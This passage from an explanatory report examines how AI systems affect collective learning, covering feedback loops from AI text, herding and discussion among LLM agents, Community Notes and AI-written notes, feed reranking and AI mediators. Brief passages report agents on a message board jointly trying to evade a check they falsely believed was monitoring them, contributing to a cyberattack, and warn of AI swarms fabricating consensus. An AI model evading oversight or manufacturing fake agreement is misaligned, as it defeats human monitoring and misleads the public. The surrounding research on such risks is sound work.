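AI text is less common on websites that are more central in the web's network of links. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The most central group has only about 900 sites, but someone following links at random would spend around 30% of their time there. AI text appeared on about 6% of pages on American government and university domains and 29.5% of pages on .com sites.

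These figures don't measure how much of a model's training data came from AI, because developers filter and weight what they collect. They also don't show that the text is wrong. For example, someone may use AI to correct the spelling in a first-hand report, which would add no error to the loop.

There is also evidence that AI systems influence what people believe. The conversation experiments above moved people's views in either direction. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports a February 2026 survey in which 60% of American adults said they ever read the AI summaries above search results. If those people gave the summaries 30% of their weight on a question, average reliance would be 0.18.

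These studies don't follow a particular error through the whole loop, from an AI system into people's beliefs, then into new text, and back into a later model. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments on how training weights affect learning. Until someone runs such experiments, the loop is a plausible risk of unknown size.

### Following an error through the loop

The most direct test starts with a list of an AI system's recorded errors. The assessor then checks whether the system's users come to believe these errors, whether the errors appear on new web pages, and whether the next version of the system repeats them. The assessor should also track equally plausible errors that the system didn't make, for comparison. Otherwise, a common misconception that people and AI systems both learned from an old book could be mistaken for one that the system spread and then learned back from people.

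A developer can run a better test by training two versions of its next model. The first uses the usual data, and the second leaves out text that the developer can trace to the old model or that users wrote after consulting it. If the first version repeats 30 of 100 errors the old model made and the second repeats 18, the loop accounts for about 12 of the repeated errors. The developer should also compare the two versions on recent events, because leaving out new text can remove news and corrections as well as errors.

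Outsiders can estimate the quantities in Acemoglu and colleagues' model by surveying people and questioning the chatbot repeatedly. If one group's average estimate is 28, the other's is 58 and the chatbot answers 52, the second group's apparent training share is (52 − 28)/(58 − 28), or 0.8. This works only for questions on which the chatbot has no other evidence and has stopped changing its answer. Outsiders can estimate persistence by waiting for public opinion to shift. If people's average belief falls from 58 to 48 and the chatbot's answer falls from 58 to 57 in a week, its persistence is about 0.9 a week.

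Homophily and reliance are harder to measure, so the assessor should calculate the learning gap for a range of plausible values. If the AI system narrows the gap throughout that range, the assessor can conclude that it helps without knowing the network precisely. If it narrows the gap only when both groups use it, the assessor should then find out who uses it.

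## Testing networks in which AI agents take part

AI agents that post, rate posts, summarise discussions and answer each other can add messages to a network without adding new evidence. A neighbour usually has a test strip to check with, while a hundred agents may have only the same web page.

Suppose 100 residents each post a strip reading, and $k$ agent accounts all post one further reading, which is as precise as a strip. Readers give every account equal weight. The repeated reading then gets a share $k/(100+k)$ of the attention and each strip gets $1/(100+k)$. The effective crowd size is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

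$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(100+k)^2}{100+k^2}$$

| Accounts posting the same reading | Effective crowd size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 900 | 1.2 |

One account adds a useful reading, but ten accounts repeating that reading reduce the crowd's effective size by about two fifths, from 100 to about 60, even though the reading is as good as anyone else's. If the ten had readings from separate sensors, they would raise the effective size to 110.

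Agents can also mislead each other. *Flag Game* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents on a shared message board spread the false belief that a check was monitoring them. Their joint effort to evade this imaginary check helped motivate a large cyberattack.

### Herding among agents

In a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, people in separate groups chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and each group saw its own running count of downloads. Songs that happened to get an early lead tended to keep it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the design for AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They ran it once with each of 13 language models, using 12,960 agents each time.

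Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles listed either in random order or from most to least recommended.

Seeing the counts shifted every model's recommendations away from those it made independently. By the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times the shift in humans when the songs were in random order, and four times when popular songs came first. Other models shifted 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

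The human groups also tended to recover from chance early differences in popularity. In 15 of 16 groups, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The agents showed no such pattern, and when popular songs were listed first, the average change was close to zero. This was also true of reasoning models, so a model that herds less may still fail to correct itself.

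The comparison with people is rough. The agents read lyrics, whereas people had listened to the songs, and Hashemi and colleagues say only a matched human experiment could rule out such differences as the cause. All the agents in a population used the same model, they could not talk to each other, and a longer run might have brought some correction. Because a song has no correct rating, the experiment shows how agents amplify early choices but does not measure how often they end up believing something false.

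### When discussion helps

Agents that exchange arguments can do better than agents that see only counts. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds while trying to agree. In all four tasks, the answer they agreed on was more accurate than the average of their first answers.

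| Task | Questions | Best single model compared with the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Counting discs in a jar | 14 photographs | Google's was better |
| Predicting which papers a conference accepted | 100 papers | Anthropic's was better |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 50 records, half with sabotage | No clear difference |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 results | Google's was better |

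The gains were moderate. In the jar task, a model's typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3.0 before the discussion and 2.5 after it. For the jars and the papers, discussion among groups of three copies of one model did no better than averaging the copies' separate answers.

In the last column, the best model alone often beat the mixed group, which is a reason to be careful about mixing models. But the best model changed from task to task, so a mixed group is a sensible choice for someone who can't tell in advance which model to trust.

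Copies of the same model can gain from discussion on other kinds of problem. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI groups with 500 human group chats on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Discussion raised the average score of groups of three copies of Qwen3-14B from 0.73 to 0.85. A logic puzzle may suit copies better than a jar of discs because one copy can point out a flaw in another's argument. Mixing models also helped in this study, but only because different models started with different answers.

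The AI groups followed majorities more often than human groups did, settled on an answer sooner, and brought up less of what only one member had noticed. When only one of the three agents started with the right answer, the group finished below its best member's starting score about half the time. This happened in 35% of runs even when all three started right. Human groups did no better when only one member started right, falling below their best member in 53% to 79% of cases. Tak and colleagues used smaller models because groups of GPT-5 agents scored 98%, which left little to study.

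### Pooling or herding

Golub and Jackson's condition, that nobody's influence stays large as the network grows, also applies to agents that average what they read. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, add that an agent may take in only part of what reaches it. They model the share of agent $i$'s attention that goes to source $j$ as:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

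Here $s_{ij}$ is how much $i$ sees of $j$, multiplied by $j$'s prominence in the network, and $\beta$ is the width of attention. Suppose an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Width of attention ($\beta$) | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (narrow) | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 (wide) | 39% | 33% | 29% |

If the same source comes top for every other agent and attention is narrow enough, the effective crowd size is at most 8, however many agents join. With very wide attention and links that run both ways, it approaches:

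$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is agent $i$'s number of links. This equals the full number of agents only if they all have the same number of links. If ten agents have 50 links each and ninety have 10, the 100 agents are worth 58. The formula also assumes independent signals, so copies of a model that make the same mistakes are worth far fewer.

In one test, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers placed a confident but wrong agent at the centre of the network. They controlled attention by choosing which messages each agent received. Widening attention raised the share of right answers by 64 percentage points. Narrow attention made accuracy collapse only when the wrong agent was at the centre. Because the researchers chose the messages, the result mainly concerns how designers should route them. It doesn't show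 how selectively a model reads a long discussion when it receives all of it.

Spreading attention more evenly does not guarantee the truth. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 agents judging claims about climate change, with no dominant agent. He first put 31,824 questions to single agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that the chance of a right judgement was roughly:

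$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = h + \frac{b_R R - b_W W}{1+0.9\,(R+W)}$$

$R$ and $W$ are the numbers of messages the agent reads on the right and wrong sides, and $b_R$ and $b_W$ are their strengths. The denominator makes each message count for less as the agent receives more of them. The term $h$ is the agent's leaning before it reads anything, which depends on the claim and its wording.

From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents. He recorded the prediction before running any groups, and it failed. In 1,414 runs, the right side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 75% of agents started on the right side, it won only 28% to 45% of the time. When few agents started on the right side, cutting the average inbox from about ten messages to about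 four reduced wrong outcomes only from 98% to 75%.

The main error was in $h$. An agent with an empty inbox had a 72% chance of being right about a typical claim in the first set of questions, but between a 54% and 63% chance for the four claims in the group experiment. With the correct values of $h$, the same formula reproduced most of the results.

This model also tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted. All four claims were false, and on average between 0% and 43% of agents ended with the correct answer. When Fukushima reworded the claims so that affirming them was correct, 98% to 100% did. This complicates the more optimistic finding of a review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), that networks of AI agents tend to converge on accurate answers because the models lean towards correct information. If the correct answer in a test is usually "yes", agents that tend to agree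 will score well even if they can't tell true claims from false ones.

The bias is not universal. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, did not consistently follow the assertion, and the method predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no detectable bias, though Fukushima did not test it in groups.

### People and agents together

The experiments on herding, discussion and pooling above used networks of only AI agents, so they can't show how people respond when agents join their network. Experiments that put people and agents in one network have mostly measured agreement rather than accuracy.

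Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had members of a group describe an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners for 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in a human-only group. They were 23% less alike when agents made up a third of the group and 14.5% less alike when agents made up half. When agents made up three quarters, agreement was high again, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. The agents already supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions when they made up a third of the group.

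An abstract shape has no correct description, so these groups had no truth to find. Their results still show that the effect of agents need not grow in proportion to their number. The effect also depended on the model, since a weaker model at the same one-third share caused no such loss of agreement.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, asked networks of 25 people, AI agents or both whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.45 among people, 0.36 on average among agents and 0.20 in a network with half of each. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Judging by the 21 runs with agents alone, results typically vary by about 0.3 from run to run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose the statement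 their group would most likely accept, not the one they thought was true.

Two experiments did measure people's accuracy, though the participants consulted AI systems instead of sharing a network with them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people AI advice on questions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. Three advisers helped more than one, but five helped no more than three. If the advisers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. When the advisers nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

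Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a scientific question. People who read the debate improved from 41% right to 58%, while those who heard one adviser argue for one answer did not improve. Although 58% is still not much better than guessing between two answers, the result suggests that agents can help people by presenting both sides. Weaker AI judges improved less consistently. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority. When the panel mixed different models, judges in a wrong minority gave up their answer more often.

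### Coordinated accounts

Somebody who controls many agents can also make a false claim look popular. Suppose 100 residents post strip readings that average 44 milligrams, and fake accounts all post 70. If readers average every post they see, 30 fake accounts are enough to raise the estimate to the limit of 50. That is only 23% of the posts people see, a share that may be easy to reach on an obscure local question.

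Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated agents could infiltrate communities, imitate their members and fabricate a consensus. They base this forecast on what the technology allows, not on measured harm. More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, still lists the effect on perceived consensus as something researchers need to test. It also recommends measuring the degree of coordination, because people may edit the messages or direct the campaign.

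The closest measurements are indirect and don't show how many people a hidden campaign would convince, or for how long. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants knew their advice came from AI, and nobody was trying to deceive the agents in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment.

### Three tests

The assessor should begin by counting independent signals instead of accounts, recording the first-hand evidence behind each account and grouping accounts that depend on the same source. Shared sources are often hidden. To find them, the assessor can run a private copy of the network, change one figure on a web page and see which agents change their answers. If 400 of 500 equally weighted accounts change their answers and have no other evidence, the 500 are worth at most 1.6 independent signals.

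In the second test, the assessor gives the same evidence first to copies of one model and then to a mixture of models, and compares both groups with the best single model. The agents' first answers matter as much as their final ones, because a mixture whose members all start with the same answer is unlikely to gain much. When agents make up only part of the population, the assessor should also test several proportions of agents, since no one could have predicted Chen and colleagues' results at one third from those at one eighth.

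The third test is to plant a false early majority. The assessor assigns starting answers at random and lets the group talk, with everyone holding the same evidence in every version. That evidence must be good enough to settle the question, or failure to recover proves little. Suppose two networks of agents give these results, with 20 groups for each starting point:

| Members who start with the right answer | First network: groups that end right | Second network: groups that end right |
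|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 19 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 9 |

The first network usually recovers from a false majority. The second usually loses the right answer even when most members start with it, so adding well-informed members may not be enough to fix this. Twenty groups give only a rough estimate, since a result of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

The assessor should word each question both ways, as "the water is safe" and "the water is unsafe", to catch agents that affirm whatever they read. Some groups should run much longer than the rest, in case recovery is slow. If people take part, the assessor should also run matching groups without agents, to measure how well people recover by themselves, and should tell all the participants the right answer afterwards.

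## Choosing changes that repair a failed condition

Once the tests show which condition has failed, the assessor can look for a change that addresses it. Feeds are a good place to start because platforms and researchers have tried several changes to them on large numbers of real users.

### Approval from opposed groups

*Bridging-based ranking*, an alternative to ranking by engagement, favours content that people who usually disagree with each other approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

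X doesn't ask raters for their views. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how an algorithm infers them from the ratings alone. It predicts each rating as:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is rater $u$'s predicted rating of note $n$, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The general tendency to call notes helpful is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is the rater's own generosity. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are $f_u$ and $f_n$, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's score, $i_n$, measures approval that viewpoints don't explain. Statisticians call this method *matrix factorisation*, because it reduces a large table of ratings to a few numbers for each rater and note. X displays a note if its score reaches 0.40 and it passes some other checks.

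The algorithm chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoints where it can. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty on a note's score has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that pull the score towards zero.

Suppose residents of the hill and the river rate notes about the well. To keep the arithmetic short, we can fix the hill's viewpoint at 1 and the river's at −1, and set everyone's baseline, $\mu + i_u$, at 0.25. The algorithm then chooses $i_n$ and $f_n$ to minimise:

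$$\sum_u (r_{un} - 0.25 - i_n - f_u f_n)^2 + 9\,i_n^2 + 1.8\,f_n^2$$

| Note | Hill residents who find it helpful | River residents who find it helpful | Viewpoint ($f_n$) | Score ($i_n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| C | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Notes A and B both have 80% approval, but only B reaches 0.40, because all of A's support comes from the hill. Everyone who rated note C found it helpful, but ten ratings are too few. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, its score would be 0.59.

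The real algorithm also places everyone on a single line, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If a town is divided between homeowners and tenants as well as between hill and river, a note could win approval at both ends of the line and still appeal only to homeowners.

### Effects and delays

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), tested whether notes change what people believe. In a survey experiment, people who saw high-scoring notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate test on the platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

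Later studies measured how notes affected the posts themselves. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, summarize the result as a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a research group that first estimated a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

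Delay probably explains part of the difference. Laprevotte reports that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, and cites research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. If a note cuts later sharing by 46% but arrives after 80% of the sharing would have happened anyway, it prevents only about 9% of the total. A note that arrived after 20% would prevent about 37%.

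X displays about 9% of Community Notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the midterm elections. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the researcher Renée DiResta describes a rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The rumour was easy to disprove, and people wrote roughly fifty notes doing so, but X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree.

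Laprevotte proposes that X display a note as soon as its ratings match or exceed those of several already displayed notes on eight measures. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 that X had not displayed, and a sample of ordinary people rated them about as highly as the notes that only X's rule selected. But the rule missed about a quarter of the notes X did display, and it displayed the notes that both rules selected a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. It would therefore improve coverage more than speed.

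### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI systems that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. The daily number of helpful notes has since risen 86%. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, X's writer was first 60% of the time.

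In an independent study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher (0.21 versus 0.18). These ratings show that people found the notes helpful, but don't establish that the notes were accurate.

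AI writers solve a shortage of notes, but they also make many notes depend on the same source. A systematic mistake by X's AI writer could affect half of all displayed notes unless human raters catch it. SpaceXAI also trained one of the writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful, so mistakes that appeal to raters could persist. An assessor should check a sample of AI-written notes against the original evidence and report separate results for notes that share a writer.

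AI writers may also struggle to reach that evidence. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that state and local government websites often blocked her bot, which then had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published.

### Reranking whole feeds

Changing the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension reordered some participants' feeds for a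 week.

| | Experiment with fewer hostile posts | Experiment with more hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (out of 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The two effects are in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them. Neither change measurably affected how much people used X or how often they shared posts. But the intervals are wide, and a week is too short to show whether the effects last.

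*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months, people in the treatment groups saw feeds reordered in one of five ways. One method replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. This is close to bridging-based ranking, but it used predicted approval instead of real ratings.

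Across all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. This was one of ten main outcomes, and its p-value was just below the usual 5% threshold, so it could be due to chance, but Piccardi and colleagues' similar finding makes that less likely. The approval method alone had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

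None of the five methods improved people's knowledge of the news, even though one added posts from 95 credible news organisations. That method reduced hostility but made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. These experiments are good evidence that reranking can make people a little less hostile, but not that it helps them learn. The extension worked only on computers and couldn't change what other people posted, so a platform that reranked everyone's feed might have a larger effect.

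### Showing where claims come from

When many posts repeat one source, the obvious repair is to show readers which posts share it. Suppose a resident sees five posts saying that the well is unsafe, all based on one test strip, and three posts saying that it is safe, each based on a separate strip. Each strip is right 70% of the time. A resident who counts all eight posts as separate evidence will be 84% sure that the well is unsafe. One who knows about the shared strip will count one result against three and be 84% sure that it is safe.

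This works only if people use the information. If 42% of residents clicked a link and discovered the shared strip, residents overall would still, on average, put the chance that the water is unsafe at 56%. The 42% figure is the share of chatbot news users who told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through. A label on the posts, such as "five posts, one test", would reach more residents.

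Readers seem to prefer labels that give reasons. Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted Community Notes more than simple misinformation warnings, largely because the notes explained what was wrong. That research concerned false claims, so it doesn't show whether labeling reports that share a source would stop people from counting the same evidence twice. An assessor could test this by showing the label to a random subset of readers and asking everyone how sure they are of the claim.

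Links can also make the evidence look more varied than it is, for example when five linked articles all rely on the same press release. The label should lead to the original test, document or witness wherever possible.

### Asking more than one model

Since models often make the same mistakes, a second chatbot is most useful for finding questions that need checking. Suppose a resident asks two chatbots a series of yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, they will disagree on about 20% of the questions and both be wrong on about 10%. A resident who checks reliable first-hand evidence whenever the chatbots disagree can halve the error rate by checking about one question in five.

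If the errors were independent, the same method would leave only 4% of answers wrong, though the resident would have to check 32% of the answers. Adding more chatbots brings smaller benefits, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. For important questions, the time is better spent on one independent source than on a fourth chatbot.

### Paying and crediting people who gather evidence

If people stop testing their wells because a chatbot answers their questions, the town can pay for tests. In the earlier example of a changing well, five strips a year left a 15% chance of wrongly calling the water unsafe. Adding one laboratory test a year, with a typical error of 5 milligrams, would reduce this to about 5%. Sixteen more strips would do the same, so the town should compare costs before paying residents by the strip.

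Payment per reading also gives people a reason to invent readings, so the town would need to repeat some tests. Public credit costs less, and there is some indirect evidence that recognition matters. Laprevotte cites a finding that people whose first Community Note was displayed were far more likely to write another. But these people may have been keener or better at writing notes to begin with. The finding also concerns volunteers who write corrections, many of which draw on other people's reporting.

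AI writers could reduce this recognition. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues interpret this as AI extending human work. The figure could also arise if people skip posts that already have an AI note, so the platform should track how many notes people write on comparable posts without an AI note.

Giving people credit for agreeing with everyone else can do harm. In September 2022, Community Notes began to reward ratings that matched a note's eventual status and penalise those that didn't. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Other changes on the platform may have contributed, but existing raters shifted more than newcomers did. Alimohammadi and colleagues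 propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. For measurable facts such as nitrate levels, a town can do better still by rewarding readings that match a later laboratory test.

### AI mediators

When two groups rarely hear each other, an AI mediator can summarise for each what the other knows. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024). Participants write down their opinions, one language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants then criticise the leading statement and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators.

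People can like a statement that is false. Córdova and colleagues' experiment with an AI facilitator is better evidence on learning because its groups had a right answer to find.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that an AI mediator could also set out exactly where a group agrees and disagrees, as an agenda for further discussion. For factual questions, this is more useful than a compromise. If the hill group believes the nitrate level is 30 and the river group believes it is 60, "about 45" may satisfy everyone, but learning that they used different brands of test strip tells them what to check next.

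*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so their attention limits what a mediator can achieve. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. These representatives would need to know people's evidence as well as their opinions.

The benefit for learning can be large in theory. Suppose two equal streets have a homophily of 0.8 and start with beliefs 20 milligrams apart. They need 14 rounds of conversation to come within one milligram of each other, but only seven if everyone gives 20% of their attention to a summary that reports the average of both streets' current beliefs.

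### Objections and side effects

As critics object, cross-group approval rewards agreement, not truth. The Community Notes score doesn't measure accuracy, so a false note that appealed equally to both sides would score as well as a true one. But agreement between opponents can still be good evidence. If two groups are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time. If both groups got their answers from the same chatbot, the figure stays at 70% because their agreement adds no evidence.

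In practice, displayed notes seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found that 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. True notes that one side rejects are a larger problem. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Readers should therefore learn very little from the absence of a note. If 93.1% of false posts and all true posts lack one, someone who is 50% sure a post is true should become only 52% sure when they see no note.

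Another objection is that somebody must choose a ranker's or mediator's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes critics who argue that the choice of goal, training data and method of combining opinions already favours a particular idea of what deliberation is for. One of them, Volpe, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. But a platform that ranks by engagement has also chosen a goal, usually without asking its users. A reasonable response is to publish the goal, let outsiders inspect the algorithm, as X does with Community Notes, and measure whether people's beliefs become more accurate.

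A repair for one condition can damage another. More links between groups spread new evidence but can increase double counting. The mediator that halved the time to agreement would do harm if its summaries were always 5 milligrams too high. Each round would raise everyone's estimate by one milligram, so after seven rounds a town that started with a correct average of 44 milligrams would estimate 51 and reject safe water. After any repair, the assessor should retest all the conditions.

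### Getting the data

Outsiders need platforms' data to run many of these tests. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two ways researchers can get data from very large platforms and search engines under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, or a national regulator can vet them for access to restricted data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says that restricted data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. The recommendation histories could show whether a feed selects posts that match people's beliefs.

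The vetted route opened in October 2025. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). One team reports that it applied on the first day, waited about 80 working days and was rejected for failing five of seven criteria, including proof of its researchers' status and of their independence from commercial interests (DSA Observatory, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). An assessor with a deadline should therefore also recruit volunteers who will share their own feeds.

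### Matching repairs to failures

The table below combines these repairs with others that follow from the earlier tests, such as slow updating, local aggregators and impartially chosen examples.

| Failure | Sign | Repair | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed selects by engagement | Wrong posts are more common in feeds than among eligible posts | Cross-group approval, with fast corrections | Good for reducing the sharing of corrected posts; weak for knowledge |
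| Hidden common source | Many accounts change their answers when one page changes | Labels that show the original source | Weak; few people follow links |
| Shared errors | High error correlation | Different models, with first-hand checks when they disagree | Mixed |
| One source dominates | Influence above about 0.3 | Separate systems for different topics or places | Mainly theory |
| Falling contributions | Fewer new first-hand observations | Payment and credit for verified evidence | Weak and indirect |
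| Chatbot repeats users' beliefs | Answers change with the user's stated opinion | Instructions to put accuracy first, and impartial examples | Moderate, from short experiments |
| Retraining loop | New models repeat old models' errors | Slow updating and fresh human evidence | Mainly theory |
| Groups rarely learn from each other | The gap between their beliefs closes slowly | AI mediator that reports each side's evidence | Moderate for agreement; limited for accuracy |
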